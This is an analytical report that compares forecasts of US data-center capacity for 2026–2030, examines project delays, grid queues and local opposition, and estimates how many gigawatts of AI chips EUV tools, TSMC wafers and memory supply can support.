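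These slower forecasts do conflict with those of Goldman and SemiAnalysis. Goldman forecasts 50 GW of additions across 2026 and 2027, and SemiAnalysis forecasts about 51 GW if its 2027 figure is near 30 GW. The two differ mainly on how much of that arrives in 2026. If either is right, the United States will have about 95 GW by the end of 2027 and would need to add only 23 GW over the following three years to match BloombergNEF's forecast. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) is closer to BloombergNEF's forecast. It projects that US capacity will double in three years, which is 26% a year, and lists about 45 GW of IT capacity in the known US pipeline.

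Forecasts disagree because forecasters make different assumptions about power supply and construction speed. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-center demand in a year, and its forecast depends on how quickly on-site gas plants can add to that. SemiAnalysis expects developers to bypass the grid on a much larger scale. Goldman's analysts think heavy spending could shorten construction to as little as one year.

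Morgan Stanley and SemiAnalysis disagree about more than scope. Morgan Stanley's figures imply about 22 GW in 2026, which is 72% of Patel's figure for that year. For 2028, they imply only 56% of Patel's figure. If the only difference were that Morgan Stanley left out some companies, the percentage should stay roughly constant, unless those companies were growing much faster than the rest.

### The dispute over 2027

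Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter, showed SemiAnalysis' data on the All-In Podcast in the fall of 2026 and called its forecast of 43 GW for 2027 too aggressive. His own guess, which he called a hunch, was about 25 GW. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote their October article partly in reply, and by then their own forecast had passed 50 GW. The 43 GW figure may come from an earlier version of the forecast or cover a narrower group of data centers.

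Their best evidence is satellite pictures of 40 campuses due to add more than 24 GW in 2027. Most are more than half finished, with cooling and electrical equipment already installed outside. If all 40 open on time, Gerstner's figure of 25 GW leaves only about 1 GW for all other sites. If 72% of their capacity opens on time, in line with the historical rate, they supply 17 GW, which leaves 8 GW for all other sites. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say several hundred other sites are also in advanced construction, so 25 GW looks too low.

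The case for 50 GW is weaker. They count 60 GW under construction, so five-sixths of it would have to open in 2027 to reach 50 GW, unless projects that had not yet started make up the difference. Applying the historical 72% to all 60 GW gives 43 GW, and Goldman's 60% gives 36 GW. These estimates are rough because some of the 60 GW is probably not due until 2028, which would lower them, and very fast projects could raise them.

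SpaceX accounts for much of the possible upside. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos (2026), in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, expect it to go from 2 GW at the end of 2026 to about 10 GW a year later. The added capacity, about 8 GW, would equal 16% of the 50 GW. SpaceX builds unusually fast. Its "MiniHard" building was on course for 450–500 MW about five months after the walls started going up. But 8 GW would take at least 16 buildings of that size, and in August SemiAnalysis was still listing sites that SpaceX might choose.

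SemiAnalysis also points to construction starts and leases. US hyperscalers started building more capacity in a single quarter than ever before, and two of them account for much of the increase. The body of the October article puts binding data-center leases signed in 2026 at slightly under $1 trillion, though its headline gives $1.3 trillion. Leases are good evidence that customers want the capacity and have committed to pay for it, but weaker evidence of when it will be available. Microsoft, for example, signed contracts for more than 10 GW in roughly the first seven months of 2026, but those contracts add capacity in late 2027 and 2028.

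Outsiders can't check most of this because SemiAnalysis does not publish the list of sites and dates behind its totals. It sells the model to hyperscalers, equipment makers and investors as an Excel workbook with quarterly updates, separately from its newsletter, and its articles advertise the model. But paying customers also give the firm a reason to be accurate. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that its forecast of the capacity that North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months. The forecast was stable, but its accuracy can be checked only once the data centers are finished.

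Even if developers finish 50 GW of data-center buildings in a year, less than 50 GW of computing capacity might start running that year. Musk expects chips to sit unused in 2027 for lack of buildings, while Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think processors and memory could become the main shortage in 2027 or 2028. In that case, some finished buildings would have to wait for chips.

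## How reliable have announced dates and past forecasts been?

Many data centers open later than their developers announced. Even so, the industry as a whole has recently grown faster than several well-known forecasters expected.

### The dispute over 2026

In February 2026, *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reported that developers had announced 777 data centers larger than 50 MW since 2024, totaling 190 GW, based on a count by the research firm Sightline Climate. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, although sites this large typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Of the capacity due in 2025, 26% was delayed. Wang concluded that 30–50% of the 2026 capacity could be late.

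That forecast was of delays worldwide. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline had found only nine outright cancellations, and that smaller and newer developers were late most often. Sightline also expected a record year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline had counted nearly 6 GW opened in 2025. If 30–50% of the 16 GW were late, 8–11 GW would still open in 2026.

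Journalists made the claim stronger as they repeated it. On April 1, Bloomberg reported Sightline's figures for the United States. According to the summary in Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026), about 12 GW was due in 2026, with only a third under construction. Tom's Hardware's headline, *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*, presented the forecast as something that had already happened. Sightline had encouraged this reading by warning in its own headline that half of the 2026 pipeline "may not materialize". In July, Patrizio's *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (2026) credited the estimate to another firm, Currence. All the main figures match Sightline's from February, so the article is not evidence from a second count.

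Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis object that Sightline's list is too short, because two hyperscalers alone were building more than Sightline counted for the whole country. Goldman Sachs's figures support them. It puts new US capacity in 2025 at 8.5 GW, while Sightline's worldwide total is less than 6 GW. Sightline leaves out small sites and anything announced before 2024, so its list overrepresents new and very large projects, which are the most likely to be delayed.

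SemiAnalysis also argues that most of the capacity counted as delayed never had a realistic date. For example, Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus, Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. Anyone who accepted that date would now count the 300 MW as delayed. SemiAnalysis assigns projects like this to 2028 or later, so their delays don't change its forecast for 2026.

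Sightline's numbers are also hard to reconcile. For 8–11 GW to open in 2026, 3–6 GW would have to come from sites with no visible construction in February. Either Sightline had missed some construction, or it expected several gigawatts to go from bare land to operation in about ten months.

In June 2026, The Register reported a separate count by the bank Jefferies, which found 24 GW due in the United States that year, with 12 GW under construction. The ratio is again about half, but both numbers are at least twice Sightline's. For 2027 and 2028, Jefferies found that substantial construction had yet to begin on as much as 80% of planned capacity. Some of that capacity could still arrive on time, because a site due in late 2028 does not need to break ground by mid-2026.

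SemiAnalysis's main evidence for its own accuracy is that its North American forecasts for the end of 2026 changed little over six months, by about 1% for hyperscalers' own sites and less than 5% for leased ones, but stable forecasts can still be wrong. In June, the firm also called its forecast of 1.7 GW for CoreWeave at the end of 2026 a success because it matched CoreWeave's own guidance, though the actual capacity was not yet known.

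The evidence for 2026 is still partial. Goldman counted 2.2 GW of US openings in the first quarter, so openings must average almost 4 GW in each remaining quarter to meet its forecast for the year. The property firm CBRE found that capacity under construction in North America was nearly 6% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier (Construction Owners, *Data center boom hits late-2025 slowdown*, 2026). Construction then reached a record in the first half of 2026, and only 1.4% of capacity in the main markets was vacant (Vincent, *CBRE*, 2026). Epoch AI's data imply, with a wide margin of error, that AI sites worldwide will add about 23 GW over the year, more than everything on Sightline's list for 2026. So far, capacity appears to be growing rapidly, with many projects late, and there is no sign in these figures that half the industry's construction has stopped.

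Despite the dispute, the two published records of delays are similar. Sightline reported that 26% of capacity ran late in 2025, and the historical record behind Goldman's forecast implies 28%.

### Two late projects

Nebius, a company that rents out AI computers, is the customer for a planned 300 MW campus in New Jersey. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data center in the United States. In March 2025 it promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. It planned to finish the first 50 MW building in four months by using precast materials and assembling much of the plant in factories.

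Knuhtsen and colleagues used company statements and satellite images to reconstruct what followed. Late equipment from a few suppliers added two months. The walls and roof went up very quickly, but installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took far longer. In September an executive wrote that the full building was about to be ready, but images showed only enough chillers for half of it. The first 25 MW came into service around October. In mid-December crews were still installing the other chillers, so the site had about 25 MW in service instead of the promised 100 MW. SemiAnalysis estimates that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026.

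DataOne was four or five months late, but its total time of 10 to 11 months was still fast. Its schedule had left no room for ordinary problems. An analyst who judged progress by the building's shell would also have expected completion too early.

Project Jupiter, Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico, had trouble getting air permits. Its developer, STACK Infrastructure, planned to begin operating in the last quarter of 2026 with two gas-fired power systems on the site. A plant that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year counts as a major source of pollution and faces a stricter review. The applicant requested separate permits for the two systems, with limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State officials calculated that the systems could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and doubted that anyone could enforce limits so close to the threshold.

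In March 2026 the state postponed its decision from April to July and ordered a public hearing, after receiving about 7,155 comments. The application left open which turbines the site would use, because that depended on what was for sale. Oracle withdrew the application in April and applied instead to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year.

The fuel cells solved the pollution problem but still needed 400,000 million Btu of gas a day, enough to generate about 2.4 GW at 50% efficiency. All of it was to come through one new pipeline, due on August 15, 2026. In March the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In April the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the route. The pipeline company did not resolve the objection within the 30 days allowed, so in May FERC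 began a full review and demanded an analysis of routes that avoid state land. The company has told FERC that no workable alternative exists.

On June 10, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected no power there before 2029. If SemiAnalysis is right, the project will be at least two years late, compared with a few months for Nebius. More workers or faster suppliers could have shortened Nebius's delay in New Jersey, but they would not have secured the right-of-way that Oracle's New Mexico campus needed.

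Inexperience, which contributed to the delay in New Jersey, is common among the largest planned projects. BloombergNEF found that companies that had never built a data center had announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, totaling 87 GW. In the last quarter of 2025, the median project in this group was 8.7 times as large as anything its developer had completed. Miller (2026) reports in *Data Centers and Power* that Aurora Energy Research found a similar pattern in a broader group. Of 277 GW of planned capacity, 145 GW belonged to newcomers and another 51 GW to companies planning at least ten times what they already operated. The remaining 81 GW belonged to operators with more modest plans relative to their size.

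### Why the Texas queue is so long

In April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing 410 GW of requests, of which data centers accounted for over 87%, or about 357 GW. 451 Research forecasts that Texas data centers will need 13.5 GW in 2026, up 36% from 2025, according to S&P Global. Even if demand kept growing at that rate, it would take almost 11 years to reach 357 GW.

A request for power commits a developer to very little. Some developers apply for several sites and build on one. Data-center providers competing for the same customer may each request power for the same computers. Other requests come from landowners who have no customer and hope to sell a site with a grid connection. Even a serious request is for the most power a site might draw years from now, when all its buildings are full.

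Subtracting the 311 GW that Knuhtsen and colleagues consider phantom from the 357 GW total leaves about 46 GW. Texas would reach that level around 2030 if demand kept growing by 36% a year. The match may be a coincidence, but 46 GW, unlike 357 GW, is at least a plausible amount of demand.

Texas tried to remove weak requests with a law, Senate Bill 6. Applicants must document that they control the site, pay at least $100,000 for a study of the connection, and agree to cut their power use when the grid is short of electricity. The fee is tiny for a serious developer, since a gigawatt of IT capacity costs about $38 billion. It matters more to someone who files many requests hoping one will become valuable. The site requirement probably deters duplicate requests more than the fee does, because a developer would have to secure land for each one.

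Knuhtsen and colleagues report that speculative filings began to slow after the law took effect. Even so, in October 2026, EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity* (2026) put requests in Texas at more than five times the state's existing electricity supply. ERCOT is also trying Batch Zero, a process in which it studies many requests together, but BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) found no evidence yet that this had helped. Although a good filter wouldn't add any power lines, it would make the queue a better guide to demand and let engineers spend their time on real projects.

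The same caution applies to national totals. SemiAnalysis counted more than 500 GW of large-load requests in the United States in December 2025 and more than 1,000 GW by June 2026, but construction did not double in those six months. Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that over half of the power capacity in announced data-center projects is unlikely to be in service by 2035. This differs from Goldman's estimate that 50–60% of the capacity due in the next year or two will open on schedule, because a late project can still open.

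### Moratoriums and local opposition

A moratorium is a temporary ban on new construction permits, which gives a local or state government time to study the effects of data centers. By April 2026, legislators had filed moratorium bills in at least 12 states, and at least four counties in Indiana had enacted bans. None of those counties had a data center. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it. Maine had less than 5 MW of data centers planned, so the ban would have had almost no effect on national capacity.

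Moratoriums on new permits removed little or none of the capacity due in 2026. They don't stop projects that already have permits, and nearly every large site due that year needed its permits before the year began. They could have a greater effect on capacity due in 2028 and later, because developers are now choosing sites for those years.

Other forms of opposition have already had larger effects. On March 31, 2026, a Virginia state court voided Prince William County's approval of the Digital Gateway, a corridor of 37 data centers on 1,760 acres. According to Sightline Climate's *Paperwork kills the biggest planned data center corridor*, the county had failed to publish a required newspaper notice properly after a clerk missed an email. Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that cancellations in places like Prince William County affect projects that have no equipment on order and were not due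 to open in 2026. But the Digital Gateway was a huge project in one of the world's most important data-center markets, so its loss could still reduce capacity later.

Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch count cited in Particle.news' *US Data Center Buildout Hits a Wall*. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that money would pay for 3.4 GW of IT capacity. The capacity would be much larger if the announced costs leave out the chips, as developers' budgets often do. Some of it will also move elsewhere, because developers often withdraw before a public vote and go to a friendlier county. This delays the projects but doesn't reduce the demand for computing.

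*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that November's midterm elections created new political risks for 191 GW of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Most forecasters expect the whole country to have less capacity than that in 2030, so many of those projects were already unlikely to open by then.

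### How past forecasts turned out

Around 2000, the best-known forecasts of computers' electricity use were far too high. Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes in 1999 that the internet used about 8% of US electricity and that the digital economy could need half the grid's power within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Jonathan Koomey, found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. Among other errors, Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts. In 2010, data centers used only about 2% of the country's electricity.

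A later overestimate extended trends in internet traffic. In its worst-case scenario, data centers would use 7,933 TWh in 2030, or 24% of the world's electricity. Patel and colleagues criticize alarmists for recycling that scenario. The IEA now expects about 970 TWh, an eighth as much.

Forecasts of AI's electricity use have more often been too low. In early 2024 the IEA projected that AI data centers would use 90 TWh in 2026. AI sites with about 18–24 GW of facility power were already running when that year began. Even the lower figure, at 60% average use and with no additions all year, gives 95 TWh:

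18 GW × 0.60 × 8,760 hours ≈ 95 TWh

If capacity grows in 2026 as Epoch AI's data imply, and average use is 70%, the total would be about 200 TWh. The IEA may count fewer sites as AI data centers, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

In March 2024, Patel and colleagues rejected the IEA's figure and used expected chip shipments to forecast that AI would need about 40 GW of IT capacity by 2026. Projecting Epoch AI's sales data suggests that the chips sold by the end of 2026 will need about 39 GW, of which roughly 29–34 GW would be in service. Patel and colleagues also expected AI's needs to pass 10 GW in early 2025, and by Epoch AI's figures, the chips sold through 2024 needed about 10 GW. Both forecasts look very good as estimates of chip sales. The first was somewhat high if it meant working data centers, though Patel and colleagues had warned that buildings might not keep up.

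Their forecast of 96 GW for all the world's data centers is harder to check. It implies about 77 GW of IT capacity in 2025, or 100 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.3. The IEA's figure for data-center electricity use that year, 485 TWh, equals an average draw of 55 GW. The forecast would therefore be right if data centers used 55% of their capacity on average, but too high if they used 70%.

In December 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that US data centers would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028, a wide range, up from 176 TWh in 2023. Its newer forecast of 649 TWh for 2030 implies about 430 TWh in 2028 if growth is steady, which is well inside the earlier range. Actual use in 2028 could still fall outside that range.

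BloombergNEF changed its forecast far more. In July 2026 it raised its December 2025 estimate of US capacity in 2030 by 52%, from about 78 GW to 118 GW, and its estimate for 2035 by 83%, from about 106 GW to 194 GW. It now expects more capacity in 2030 than it had previously expected in 2035. The December forecast could still turn out to be right, because some of the newly announced projects behind the increase will fail.

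### Late projects and low forecasts

Delays reduce a year's total by less than the share of projects that are late, because late projects from the previous year open too. Suppose that 72% of capacity opens on time, the rest opens exactly a year late, and the capacity originally due grows by 40% a year. The amount that opens in a given year, as a fraction of the amount originally due, is:

0.72 + 0.28 ÷ 1.4 = 0.92

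Only 8% would be missing, although 28% of projects were late. With two-year delays, 14% would be missing. An industry can therefore miss many of its dates and still set a record every year. Cancellations or a rising share of late projects would lower the total further. A forecaster who has already moved last year's late projects into this year's schedule should apply the full discount for delays, because those projects can't be counted again.

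For 2030, the greater problem is that the list of projects includes many that will never be built and omits others that have not yet been announced. These errors may not cancel out. Given BloombergNEF's revision and 451 Research's 56% increase in about ten months, an error of a factor of 1.5 in either direction would not be surprising. For BloombergNEF's 118 GW, that gives a range of about 79 to 177 GW.

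Recent revisions have mostly been upward, but a forecaster who added another 50% to allow for this would be assuming that the surge in demand will continue. Huber and Mills made that assumption in 1999. Today's analysts have better data on the present, because they can compare chip sales with the power and cooling equipment at real sites. Those checks limit the error in forecasts for the next year or two, but they help much less with forecasts for 2030, because nobody has yet made most of the chips that will be in use then.

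## How many gigawatts of AI chips can be made each year?

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print their finest details. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis used the expected number of those machines to estimate that the world could make about 200 GW of AI chips a year by 2030. The limit is much lower in 2027 and 2028 because TSMC and the memory manufacturers have too little factory space.

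### From wafer to server

Chips are made on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon large enough for dozens of AI processors. TSMC builds the transistors and wiring in layers, through thousands of steps. For each layer, a lithography tool shines light through a stencil-like mask onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then remove or deposit material. Patel counts about 70 layers on a 3-nanometer wafer, the type used for most new AI chips, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. About 20 of those layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the smallest patterns, and only ASML makes EUV tools.

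Each layer typically takes one to one and a half days, so a wafer spends roughly 10 to 15 weeks in the factory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make memory chips (DRAM) on other wafers and stack 8 or 12 of them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data to the processor quickly. The processor and its HBM are then packaged side by side, usually using a TSMC process called CoWoS. Epoch AI tracks advanced wafers, HBM and CoWoS as the three main inputs to an AI chip.

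Packaging, testing and server assembly add some weeks, and a server may then take three to six months after the sale to enter service. Chips from a wafer started in January will therefore probably be in use in a data center in the second half of the year. Customers have to reserve wafers much earlier. Patel reports that when Google asked for more AI chips in late 2025, TSMC could offer only 5–10% more for 2026.

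A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, according to TSMC chairman C.C. Wei in TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. Amazon, by comparison, has built a data center in eight months. A few particles can ruin a chip, so a fab must be extremely clean and replaces all its air about every three seconds. Installing the machines is also slow. ASML assembles each EUV tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes, then rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months. TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but Focus Taiwan reports that commercial production will begin only in the second half of 2027, at least 14 months later.

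A newcomer would also have to develop a manufacturing process. TSMC's Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process generation, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. Elon Musk wants a fab that makes a million wafers a month, more than any fab makes today. Patel thinks Musk could build the clean room in a year or two but doubts he could develop the process quickly.

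### How Patel gets to 200 GW

Patel's calculation, from March 2026, starts with the wafers needed for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems:

- about 55,000 3-nanometer wafers
- about 6,000 5-nanometer wafers
- about 170,000 DRAM wafers

An EUV pass is one exposure of a whole wafer. The 3-nanometer wafers need 1.1 million passes at 20 each, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Most of the other passes must be for memory, since the 5-nanometer wafers would need only 120,000 even at 20 each.

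An EUV tool exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.90 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 tools per gigawatt

Patel rounds this to 3.5. He estimates that the industry already had 250 to 300 EUV tools. He expected ASML to make about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to slightly over 100 a year by 2030. That gives about 700 tools at the end of the decade:

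700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 GW a year

SemiAnalysis usually measures IT capacity. At a PUE of 1.3, 200 GW of IT capacity requires 260 GW of facility power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week in 2030, which would use about a quarter of the 200 GW.

The figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt is SemiAnalysis's estimate. TSMC declined in October 2025 to disclose its wafer content per gigawatt, according to VectorShift. The estimate is consistent with another SemiAnalysis calculation. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that about 109,000 3-nanometer wafers could yield 700,000 more Rubin chips. At that rate, 55,000 wafers yield about 350,000 chips, so a gigawatt provides about 2,800 watts for each chip and its share of the servers and network. Dividing by Epoch AI's ratio of 1.74 implies that the chip itself would draw about 1,600 watts, which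 is plausible for this generation.

### Testing the 200 GW ceiling

The calculation assumes that every EUV tool is used for AI chips, which Patel acknowledges won't happen. Phones, laptops and ordinary servers also need chips made with these tools. If AI got half the capacity, the ceiling would be 100 GW.

The 700 tools also include those that ASML will ship during 2030, many of which won't be in production until 2031. About 600 should be in place by the end of 2029, enough for roughly 170 GW.

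Better tools would raise the ceiling. Patel left improvements out for simplicity, but ASML's newer tools are faster, and the company plans to raise the power of their light source from 500 to 1,000 watts. Chipmakers can also upgrade the tools they have. ASML's sales from service and upgrades reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). If the average tool produced 25% more than Patel assumed, the ceiling would be 250 GW. However, some of the oldest tools are slower than average, so upgrading them may only bring them up to the speed Patel assumed.

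A newer type of tool, High NA EUV, prints finer detail. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) reports that Intel has begun using it in high-volume production, but only for certain layers of some PC processors.

The ceiling is measured in gigawatts, so chips that perform more operations per watt don't raise it. It rises if the chips from each wafer draw more power and falls if each gigawatt needs more memory wafers. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much HBM per package as Rubin but only twice as many processor dies. Memory makers hope to need fewer EUV passes with 3D DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically, but they don't expect it before the end of the decade.

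Chipmakers could also return to 7-nanometer production, which is possible without EUV. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, suggested this might add 50 or 100 GW. Dylan Patel replied that because each 7-nanometer chip does less computing, an AI model has to run on more of them, and moving data between chips is slow. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighboring chips, and a tenth of that between racks.

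As evidence, Patel said that Blackwell, the Nvidia generation before Rubin, can run some large models 20 times as fast as the H100's generation, although its raw performance is only two or three times higher. But both generations use essentially the same manufacturing process, so most of that gap must come from better design, and engineers could use some of the improvements in a new 7-nanometer chip. Patel accepts that manufacturers might use old lines if computing became valuable enough. Those lines would add many gigawatts of chips but provide much less computing per gigawatt, since older processes need more power for the same work.

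ASML could reach 100 EUV tools a year in 2028, two years before Patel expected. In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the standard type of EUV tool at around 65 that year. It planned to add 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028. That would bring capacity to about 85 tools in 2027 and about 104 or 110 in 2028, depending on whether the second 30% is calculated from 2026 or 2027 capacity.

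The table starts from 275 existing tools and applies each change separately.

| Assumption | EUV tools | Ceiling in 2030 (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate, with all tools used for AI | 700 | 200 |
| Only half of the capacity used for AI | 700 | 100 |
| Only tools in place by the end of 2029 | 600 | 170 |
| 25% more output per tool | 700 | 250 |
| ASML reaches 110 tools a year in 2028 and stays there | 755 | 215 |
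| ASML grows 30% a year through 2030 | 865 | 245 |

Even if ASML grew 30% a year, the ceiling would rise by less than a quarter, because tools from earlier years make up most of the total. The share of tools used for AI matters more. With 600 tools, 25% more output from each and three-quarters of the capacity used for AI, the ceiling would be about 160 GW.

### Why the suppliers don't expand faster

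The 3.5 tools needed for each gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while Patel estimates that a gigawatt data center with its chips costs about $50 billion. So AI companies seem to have a strong incentive to pay ASML and its suppliers to expand.

In the August 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, Dwarkesh Patel pressed this point. He estimated that $6 billion of spending on a fab and its tools provides enough capacity to make one gigawatt of chips every year. At $100 billion of revenue a year from each gigawatt, chips from five years of production would earn:

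(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) × $100 billion = $1.5 trillion

The revenue figure looks high, because Dylan Patel said in the same interview that Anthropic had earned up to $50 million per megawatt, or $50 billion per gigawatt. Even at that rate, revenue would be more than 100 times the investment in the fab, though it would also have to pay for the data centers, electricity and research.

Dylan Patel said that news of demand moves slowly along the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic see the demand first. Nvidia orders somewhat less than they want, and suppliers further back plan for less still. The German company Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors for EUV tools, and in March it wasn't planning to make enough for 100 tools a year. By August it was planning to, but Patel thought demand justified more.

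Each tool needs about 18 of these mirrors, so 100 tools need about 1,800. Each mirror has many extremely thin layers, and a small defect in any of them can spoil it. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss do this work, and training more takes a long time. He thinks $10 billion would persuade Zeiss to expand faster, but someone would have to make similar offers throughout ASML's supply chain, which has more than 10,000 companies. He doesn't expect that to happen by 2028, because AI companies already need so much capital for data centers.

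Suppliers also have reason to be careful about expanding, since the chip industry has a history of booms and busts. A company that doubles its factories for a boom could still be paying for them after orders fall.

In August, Patel still forecast about 100 tools in 2030, although ASML had published its faster plan in July. In October, ASML said that even the planned increases wouldn't meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and that it was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028. Nordqvist reports that some customers were already interested in ordering tools for 2029 and 2030. Their interest doesn't yet amount to firm orders, but it suggests that the delay is getting shorter and that 100 tools is a cautious figure for 2030.

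### Factory space in 2027 and 2028

There should be enough EUV tools over the next two years for the data centers that SemiAnalysis expects. About 340 tools will be in place at the start of 2027, enough to make 97 GW of AI chips a year if all of them served AI. Making 50 GW in a year would use about half of them.

Chipmakers are short of clean-room space for their tools. TSMC's capital spending passed its earlier peak only in 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to have too little clean-room space to meet demand until about 2028. They expect that in the second half of 2026 it will run its 3-nanometer lines above their rated capacity and move some steps to other fabs. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, has said that cloud companies told him TSMC's chips were their bottleneck, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

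TSMC has responded with a 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion and another $100 billion for Arizona. It is also building 13 advanced chip and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years. A fab takes two to three years to build, so projects that start now can add little before late 2028. The fabs due to add capacity in 2027 and 2028 are already well advanced: a 3-nanometer fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027, the Arizona fab in the second half, and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production.

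In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans. There could still be a shortage of chips if the planned expansion is too small to meet demand.

### Wafers for a 50 GW year

If all 50 GW came from Rubin systems, they would need:

50 × 55,000 = 2.75 million 3-nanometer wafers a year

TSMC doesn't publish its 3-nanometer wafer output, but we can estimate it from other figures. Chiam and colleagues expect phone companies to use 437,000 of these wafers in 2026. AI takes just under 60% of the output and phones take only part of the rest, so the total must be at least about 1.1 million. Dwarkesh Patel used a rough figure of 150,000 a month, or 1.8 million a year.

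TSMC's revenue suggests an upper limit on its output of 3-nanometer wafers. The company's revenue was $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and 3-nanometer wafers provided 30% of its wafer revenue, so they brought in at most $12.1 billion. At an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer, that is about 600,000 wafers for the quarter, or 2.4 million a year.

Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share to reach 86% in 2027. The table assumes, for illustration, that total output also grows by 30% that year.

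| 3-nanometer output in 2026 (wafers) | Basis | AI wafers in 2027 | Rubin systems (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | Minimum implied by phone chips | 1.2 million | 22 |
| 1.8 million | 150,000 wafers a month | 2.0 million | 37 |
| 2.4 million | Maximum implied by TSMC's revenue | 2.7 million | 49 |

A forecast of 50 GW could still be right, even though all three figures are lower. SemiAnalysis's forecast includes data centers that don't run AI, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of the 5-nanometer process rather than the 3-nanometer one. But TSMC can't expand both processes freely, because each tool it converts to 3-nanometer work leaves fewer for Blackwell. Also, many of the chips entering service in early 2027 come from wafers made in 2026, when output was lower.

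Phone makers can't give up enough wafers to raise the figures in the table much. In 2026, all their 3-nanometer wafers would make about 8 GW of Rubin systems. By 2027, AI would already have 86% of the output, so taking the remaining 14% would raise the figures by only about a sixth.

### Memory and packaging

More processors would be of little use without more memory. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and built almost no new fabs for three or four years. When prices recovered, they took another three to six months to start building. Patel therefore expects little capacity from new fabs before late 2027 or 2028. Micron got factory space more quickly by buying a fab from a Taiwanese maker of older kinds of chips, and Patel says SK Hynix and Samsung are fitting more capacity into their existing sites.

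HBM worsens the shortage because each bit takes three to four times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of DRAM bits in 2026, but at that ratio it uses 22–28% of DRAM wafer area.

Making 50 GW of Rubin chips in a year would take roughly 40 billion gigabits of HBM, about 15% more than the 35 billion that Chiam and colleagues' figures imply for total HBM demand in 2026. This assumes about 350,000 chips per gigawatt with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, or 0.8 billion gigabits per gigawatt. The general-purpose processors that accompany the chips would need about 108 billion gigabits of ordinary memory, or 27% of all the DRAM that buyers worldwide are expected to need in 2026. There is one processor for every two Rubin chips, and each processor has 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as in the previous generation.

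Some of that memory could come from phones and PCs, whose sales fall as memory prices rise. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% drop in consumer shipments would free ordinary DRAM equal in bits to nearly 80% of HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer area per bit, so the same wafers would increase the HBM supply by only 20–26%. Chiam and colleagues expect a drop of 10–15%, and memory makers have probably planned for it already.

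Memory makers also have less reason now to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, because ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it can be as profitable. AI companies may therefore have to pay more for HBM in 2027 contracts.

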